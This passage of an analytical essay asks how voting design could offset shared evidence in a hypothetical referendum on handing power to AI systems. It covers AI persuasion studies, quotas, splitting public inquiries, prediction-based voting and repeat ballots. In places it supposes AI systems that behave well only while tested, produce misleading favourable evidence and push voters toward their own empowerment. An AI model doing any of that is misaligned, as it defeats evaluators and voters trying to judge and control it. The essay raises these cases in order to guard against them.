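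The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI system to replies as short and slow as a debater's, so it seems to come from the number of claims. Whether those claims were true made little difference. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Waldron's distinction between copying and persuasion doesn't help much here, because these people were persuaded by arguments but couldn't tell which ones rested on falsehoods.

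When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the average shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Suppose a fifth of voters had such a conversation, the AI systems all argued for the wrong answer, and each point on the scale changed the chance of voting that way by one percentage point. In an electorate with a competence of 0.51, the share of right votes would drop to 48.4 per cent on the day of the conversation, making the majority wrong, but would recover to 50.6 per cent by the time of the follow-up, making it right again. One conversation long before the vote would probably matter little, but people who use these systems every week would keep having such conversations.

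Luettgau and colleagues found a more reassuring result. They asked 1,147 people to research political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent. In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, instructing the chatbot to be persuasive or to flatter the user's existing views made no detectable difference. These experiments mostly measured belief in factual statements, while the experiments above measured opinions on policy. People who set out to learn something may also be harder to persuade than people who have agreed to a debate.

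In the second study, researching a topic moved people towards progressive views on it by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. This may be because the evidence on those topics favours such views, or because both tools draw on the same web pages. Either way, people who used different tools didn't end up with independent opinions.

### An adviser with a stake in the result

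In a vote on AI succession, unlike on most questions, a chatbot that voters consult would be describing itself, or at least AIs like it. Its developer would have decided in advance roughly how it does this.

Developers have published some of these decisions. OpenAI sets out rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, said in June 2025 that under these rules ChatGPT should treat its own consciousness as an open question and point out that there is no agreed test, but that it often just answered "no". Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. The company wrote that it could have trained Claude to deny confidently that it has interests that matter morally, but that the evidence didn't support such confidence.

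These policies are cautious, and a voter could be told much worse things than that the question is open. But if a developer has settled the answer in advance, it will be the same whether or not the system has experiences, so by Bayes's theorem it should not change a listener's odds that the system is conscious. The same is true of a "yes, I am conscious" or a "no" produced by training. Many people would nevertheless take such an answer as testimony from the only party in a position to know.

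Companies may also shape what their systems tell people about succession. Anthropic's constitution calls for extreme caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that humans could not take back, and for avoiding such decisions now where possible. If Claude's answers reflect that, many voters will hear a case against succession that started in one company's document. They might be better informed for it, but their votes would share a cause. A rival could also give its own systems the opposite slant. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could give one side an advantage in persuasion by deciding which positions their models will and won't argue for, even if both sides have equal access to the models.

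Strict neutrality wouldn't remove the problem. If all the main systems gave both sides equal space, they wouldn't push anyone towards the wrong answer, but they would understate the evidence whenever it clearly favoured one side. Voters who relied on them would see their chance of choosing correctly move towards one half.

An AI system's own interests are a further difficulty. A system that would govern badly might have reasons to recommend a "yes", so its advice would be worst when voters most needed good advice. Human candidates also recommend themselves, but voters expect this, and no candidate has ever been able to talk privately with a tenth of the electorate.

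People's own experience of using AI is one source that doesn't depend on what AI systems are trained to say about themselves. A nurse who catches a chatbot inventing a drug dose has learned something that no developer chose to tell her. Such experience probably explains some of the distrust among young Scots, and it varies by job.

Personal experience of AI has gaps, though. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that one in nine daily users had "never" encountered an AI system making something up. Given the error rates in news answers, many of them have probably seen made-up claims without noticing. Personal experience is also less independent than it feels, because so many people use the same few systems. When a company updates its model, a nurse and an accountant who both use it will find it more careful, or more charming, at the same time.

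## Whether the design of the vote can make up for shared evidence

If most voters depend on the same few news agencies, test results and AI systems, the organisers of a succession ballot could try to compensate by changing how people vote. They could require more than half the votes, give voters different evidence, ask them to predict one another's answers, or hold the vote more than once. Some changes can make the evidence less likely to mislead, or make votes less alike so that more of the mistakes offset each other. Others can only make better use of the same votes.

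### Higher quotas

Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for an amendment, and AI succession would be a bigger change than any amendment. A higher quota can also change how correlation between votes affects the verdict. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009), in *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes*, consider a jury whose members are equally competent and whose votes are equally correlated with each other. They prove that there is a quota at which the correlation makes no difference to the probability of a correct verdict. More correlation makes a correct verdict less likely under lower quotas and more likely under higher ones.

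Kaniovski (2013), in *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory*, gives the formula. For an odd number of voters *n* with competence *p* and correlation *c*, the probability that at least *k* of them are right is what it would be for independent voters, plus

½ × *c* × (*n* − 1) × [(*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) − *p*] × *D*,

where *D* is the rate at which the probability for independent voters rises with *p*. The expression in square brackets is zero when (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) equals *p*, and the correlation then drops out. For nine voters with a competence of 0.75, that happens when *k* is 7. The highest correlation the model allows for such a group is 0.25.

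| Right votes needed for a correct verdict | No correlation | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The robust quota removes the effect of correlation, but it reduces accuracy more than the correlation did and leaves the group less reliable than one of its members. Kaniovski recommends it only if reducing the effect of correlation matters more than getting the most accurate decision.

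On a succession ballot, only "yes" would need seven of the nine votes, so the two possible mistakes have to be considered separately. If "no" is correct, "yes" passes only when at least seven voters are wrong. The probability of that is about 0.001 if they are independent and 0.019 if their correlation is 0.25. So correlation still makes wrongly passing "yes", the worse mistake, about fourteen times as likely. But under a simple majority, the probability of that mistake would be 0.24, so a committee of nine that feared a wrong "yes" would have good reason to require seven votes.

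This doesn't carry over to an electorate. Kaniovski and Zaigraev think the model suits committees better, because the correlation in it has to shrink towards zero as the group grows. In Dietrich and List's model of shared evidence, by contrast, "yes" gets either about 60 or about 40 per cent of a large vote when the evidence misleads one time in five and 60 per cent of people interpret it well. A quota of 55 per cent passes exactly the results that a simple majority would pass, including those that rest on misleading evidence. A quota of two thirds blocks them all, even when succession would go well. No quota makes a successful "yes" better evidence that succession would go well, because "yes" gets about 60 per cent whether the favourable evidence is sound or misleading.

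A quota can help if the size of the majority depends on how strong the evidence is. In an earlier example, strongly favourable evidence turned up with probability 0.3 if "yes" was correct and 0.003 if "no" was, but voters might have found it hard to tell such evidence from the mildly favourable kind. Suppose 75 per cent of voters choose "yes" on strongly favourable evidence and only 60 per cent on mildly favourable evidence. With a 70 per cent quota, "yes" then passes only on the strong evidence, so a "yes" result raises the probability that "yes" is correct from 0.5 to 0.99, and voters don't have to apply a stricter standard themselves. But the quota doesn't reduce the 0.003 probability of strongly favourable evidence when "no" is correct, and that probability would be much higher if an AI system that would govern badly could produce such evidence at will.

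In that case a very large majority may even be a bad sign. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model each judgment as the sum of a part that all voters share and a private part. They call the shared part's proportion of the variation ρ, and let it differ between good and bad proposals. In a very large electorate where each person votes "yes" with probability *a*, their model implies that a quota *q* is reached with probability

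Φ[(Φ⁻¹(*a*) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(*q*)) / √ρ],

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Suppose *a* is 0.8 when succession would go well and 0.2 when it would go badly. Suppose also that voters' judgments have little in common in the first case (a ρ of 0.2) and a great deal in the second (0.8), because systems that would govern badly have given everyone the same false impression.

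| Share of "yes" votes required | "Yes" passes if correct | "Yes" passes if wrong | Probability that "yes" is correct once it has passed, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Two thirds | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 90 per cent | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| 99 per cent | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.14 |

When succession would go well, private differences nearly always lead more than one voter in a hundred to vote against it. Agreement of 99 per cent is therefore more likely to come from a shared mistake. These values of ρ are invented, and Li and Hai's measurements give little reason to expect such a large gap between them. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. For open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.58 when the item was good and 0.60 when it was bad. With a ρ of 0.6, a majority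 vote among an unlimited number of voters, each right 80 per cent of the time, would still be wrong 14 per cent of the time.

They also found that choosing the quota according to how harmful each kind of mistake would be cut the average loss by about 13 per cent compared with simple majority. Allowing for correlation as well raised this to about 16 per cent, so most of the benefit came from weighing the harms. Angere, Olsson and Genot simulated deliberating juries and advise against requiring more than a simple majority, but a wrong "yes" to succession could do far more harm than a wrong verdict. The risk of that harm is the best argument for a high quota on this ballot, and the argument would be just as strong if every voter had separate evidence.

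### Giving voters different evidence

Varied sources make votes less alike. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, uses a counterexample to show that a majority of equally competent experts need not be authoritative when they all rely on one good source. But someone has to produce the other sources, and those may be worse than the one they replace.

Da and Huang, in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, observed this trade-off on Estimize, a website where people forecast companies' earnings. They tracked how much public information each user looked at before making a forecast. Users who looked at more of it made better forecasts but gave less weight to what they knew privately. The group's consensus forecast became less accurate because it left out useful private information.

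A succession ballot could rely on one large public inquiry into AI systems or on nine small ones. In a model of the two designs, each voter reads one report and has a 0.75 probability of voting as its evidence suggests. The large inquiry's evidence is sound with probability 0.8. The nine small inquiries err independently, and each informs a ninth of the electorate, so the majority is right if at least five of the inquiries have sound evidence.

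| Inquiries | Each is sound with probability | Voter's competence | Correlation between voters | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Nine small, fairly good | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Nine small, poor | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.62 |

In both cases, splitting the inquiry makes every voter less competent and lowers the correlation by about the same amount. But the majority becomes more reliable in the first case and much less reliable in the second. Nine inquiries are better than one if each is sound more than about 63 per cent of the time.

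Similar reasoning applies to how much influence a single good source should have. Kaniovski and Zaigraev describe a model by Mulligan (2024) in which an opinion leader makes voters more competent but also more dependent on one another. In this model, it is never best for the leader to have unlimited influence.

Organisers don't have to treat all voters alike. *More, better or different* (2024) cites Hoeffding's 1956 theorem about dividing a fixed amount of competence among independent voters. If three voters each have a competence of 0.7, their majority is right with probability 0.784. If their competences are 1, 1 and 0.1, the average is still 0.7, but the majority is always right because the two infallible voters outvote the third. With a limited budget, it might therefore be better to inform slightly more than half the electorate very well than to inform everybody moderately well. That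 would be hard to justify to the rest, and the well-informed voters would have to avoid sharing a source that could mislead them all.

The nine inquiries also have to err independently, which is the hardest condition to meet. They would all examine the same few AI systems, even if they employed different people and used different methods. If there is a one in ten chance that those systems behave well only while being tested, and that this fools every inquiry, the majority can't be right more than 90 per cent of the time, however many inquiries there are.

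Voters would also talk to each other before the ballot, and would need to know how much other people's opinions added to their own. *Did You See What I Saw* studies this problem with forecasting experiments. Another person's forecast adds little to yours if it uses the same information and a lot if it doesn't, and in practice it is hard to know which is the case. If five friends tell a voter "yes", their opinions may be based on five separate inquiries or on the same one. The organisers could help by printing on each report which tests and AI systems it relied on.

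### Asking voters to predict the vote

Organisers could look for evidence that some voters already have but that is lost in a simple count, instead of producing new evidence. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking each person what the answer is and how other people will answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that turns out to be more popular than people predicted.

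Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others don't, so they expect to be outnumbered, while people who say yes expect almost everyone to agree. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual "yes" vote falls short of it. This makes "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular.

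To explain why this works, Prelec and colleagues imagine two worlds, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no. In one of their illustrations, 60 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 per cent would if it were. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between 60 and 90 per cent. If the actual vote is 60 per cent, it is lower than predicted, which shows that the answer is no. A simple count can't distinguish the two worlds because the majority says yes in both.

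Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two thirds of ideally rational people vote "yes". In both cases the "yes" voters are two thirds sure of their answer and the "no" voters five sixths sure, but the correct answer is "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. No rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. The questions do differ in how people predict others will vote. On average they expect about 81 per cent to vote "yes" on the first question and about 42 per cent on the second, so the actual 67 per cent is lower than predicted on the first and higher than predicted on the second.

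The surprisingly popular method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The improvement was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split, which gave the method little information to use. In the art questions, people tended to guess low when shown an unfamiliar work because they all relied on the same background knowledge that expensive works are rare. The average professional had a 30 per cent chance of correctly judging a $100,000 work to be expensive, while a majority vote of professionals had a 10 per cent chance. The method corrected for this by in effect lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from half to about a quarter.

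The method is attractive for a vote on succession because it needs no record of past answers. It can be used on a single question, even if nobody will ever be able to check the answer.

Palley and Soll developed a related method for numerical estimates in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019). People give their own estimate and guess the average of everyone else's, and the method, called *pivoting*, uses the difference to separate shared information from private information. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, sets out the simplest version:

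corrected estimate = 2 × average estimate − average guess about others.

Suppose a coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time, but everyone has seen the same unlucky run of tosses that suggests 60. Each person has also privately seen a different run of the same length, and these private runs average 40. People weigh both runs equally, so their estimates average 50. When they guess what others will say, they know everyone saw the shared run but have only a rough idea of the others' private runs, so their guesses stay closer to 60 and average 55. The corrected estimate is 2 × 50 − 55, or 45. Rilling's own version subtracts the 5-point difference twice and gives 40, which is exactly right here. If nobody had any private information, everyone would answer 60 to both questions, so the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 60.

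In the data Rilling analysed, the simple correction reduced the typical error by 29 per cent when everyone had seen different private tosses of the coin, but by only 8 per cent when the better-informed people all had the same additional information. An AI company's staff would probably be in the second position, because many of them learned what the public doesn't know from the same internal tests. Palley and Soll also found that the correction worked best for coins that were nearly fair and worst for very biased ones.

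On the succession ballot, the surprisingly popular method would be most useful if a minority had seen something alarming that never reached the news. Suppose engineers, nurses and officials in different places had watched AI systems disobey instructions and expected most people not to know about it. If voters predicted that "yes" would get 75 per cent and it got only 62, the method would choose "no", and that might well be the right answer.

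But a minority can expect to lose without having any special knowledge. People who oppose succession for religious reasons may know that their view is unusual, and their predictions would look like those of the engineers. The method also assumes that people know roughly how others would vote in each possible world, and they would probably get that idea from the news or a chatbot. If those sources exaggerated the public's enthusiasm for AI, "yes" would do worse than people predicted and "no" would win for that reason alone. If polls were published, voters could also repeat the latest figure as their prediction, which would leave no surprise to measure.

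Voters could also manipulate the result by predicting a low vote for the side they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system that rewards honest answers, but it is hard to see what reward would matter to someone who thinks the future of humanity is at stake.

If no voter has evidence that others lack, the vote comes out the same whichever answer is correct, and it matches what well-informed people predict. Any remaining difference between the vote and the predictions comes from people's mistakes about each other. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds the answer that best fits the available evidence, which may be wrong if the evidence is misleading. In Dietrich and List's model, a large majority already finds that answer, so asking voters for predictions would add nothing.

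### Voting more than once

A second vote can help guard against misleading evidence if the evidence has changed since the first. Suppose the evidence before each vote misleads one time in five, whichever answer is correct, and the electorate is large enough that the majority votes as the evidence suggests. If "yes" initially has a 0.5 probability of being correct, a "yes" in the first vote multiplies the odds by 4, raising the probability to 0.80. If the second vote rests on entirely separate evidence, another "yes" multiplies the odds by 4 again, raising the probability to about 0.94. If it rests on the same evidence, the second "yes" was certain to follow the first, so the probability stays at 0.80.

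Real evidence would fall somewhere in between. The table shows what happens if the second vote has some probability of using the same evidence as the first, whether sound or misleading, and otherwise uses new evidence.

| Probability that the evidence is inherited | Odds multiplied by | Probability that "yes" is correct after two "yes" votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 0.89 |
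| 0.5 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 4.75 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 |

The second "yes" would multiply the odds by 4 if the evidence were entirely separate, but with even a one in four chance of inherited evidence, it only about doubles them. Li and Hai measured something close to the last row when they asked the same language model the same question repeatedly. Its answers were so alike that a majority of three was barely better than a single answer.

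Ten years after a first vote, much of the evidence about AI would be new. People would have lived with more capable systems, researchers might be better able to look inside them, and some of the first campaign's predictions would have come true or failed. But the same theory of consciousness might still be popular, and the same companies might still run the tests. Newer AI systems would also have learned from text about the older ones, including descriptions of how people tested them. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so better systems would not necessarily make different mistakes. And a system that can recognise a test now will probably still be able to in ten years.

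Voters would change too. In Kaniovski and Zaigraev's model of learning, jurors start out independent and become more competent over time, but they also move towards a consensus, which makes the group less reliable. Competent people can take their agreement with each other as confirmation that they are right. Voters who remembered a 60 per cent "yes" might examine the new evidence less critically because the question seemed settled.

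These problems suggest timing votes by what has changed since the last one rather than by the calendar. A second vote would be worth almost nothing if only the date had changed. It would be worth more if different people had tested differently built systems, ideally with methods that nobody had described publicly when those systems were trained.

Requiring two "yes" votes also makes it harder for a correct "yes" to pass. With separate evidence, the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.64, while the probability of a wrong "yes" falls from 0.2 to 0.04. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what people think delay would cost. Let *G* be the gain from succession if "yes" is correct, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and suppose that waiting for the second vote would use up a tenth of the gain. Someone who began with even odds and has seen one "yes" can compare the two policies:

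going ahead now: 0.8*G* − 0.2*L*

going ahead only after a second "yes": 0.64 × 0.9*G* − 0.04*L*.

Waiting is better if *L* is more than 1.4 times *G*. If *L* is more than 14.4 times *G*, even two "yes" votes are not enough to justify going ahead. A second vote is therefore useful between those limits if it rests on separate evidence. If it rests on the same evidence, waiting loses a tenth of the gain for no benefit.

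Supporters of succession disagree about that tenth. Someone who hopes AI systems will cure diseases may think it far too low, because people now alive would die during the delay. It may seem far too high to someone who cares mainly about flourishing artificial minds over millions of years, since ten years is a tiny part of such a future. Both might worry that humans could destroy themselves before the second vote and lose everything succession would have brought.

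Most opponents see another decade of human control as a benefit and would gladly wait longer. But they also have a reason to dislike repeated votes. If governments and companies kept handing decisions to AI systems between votes, people might depend on those systems so heavily by the second ballot that "no" was no longer a practical choice.
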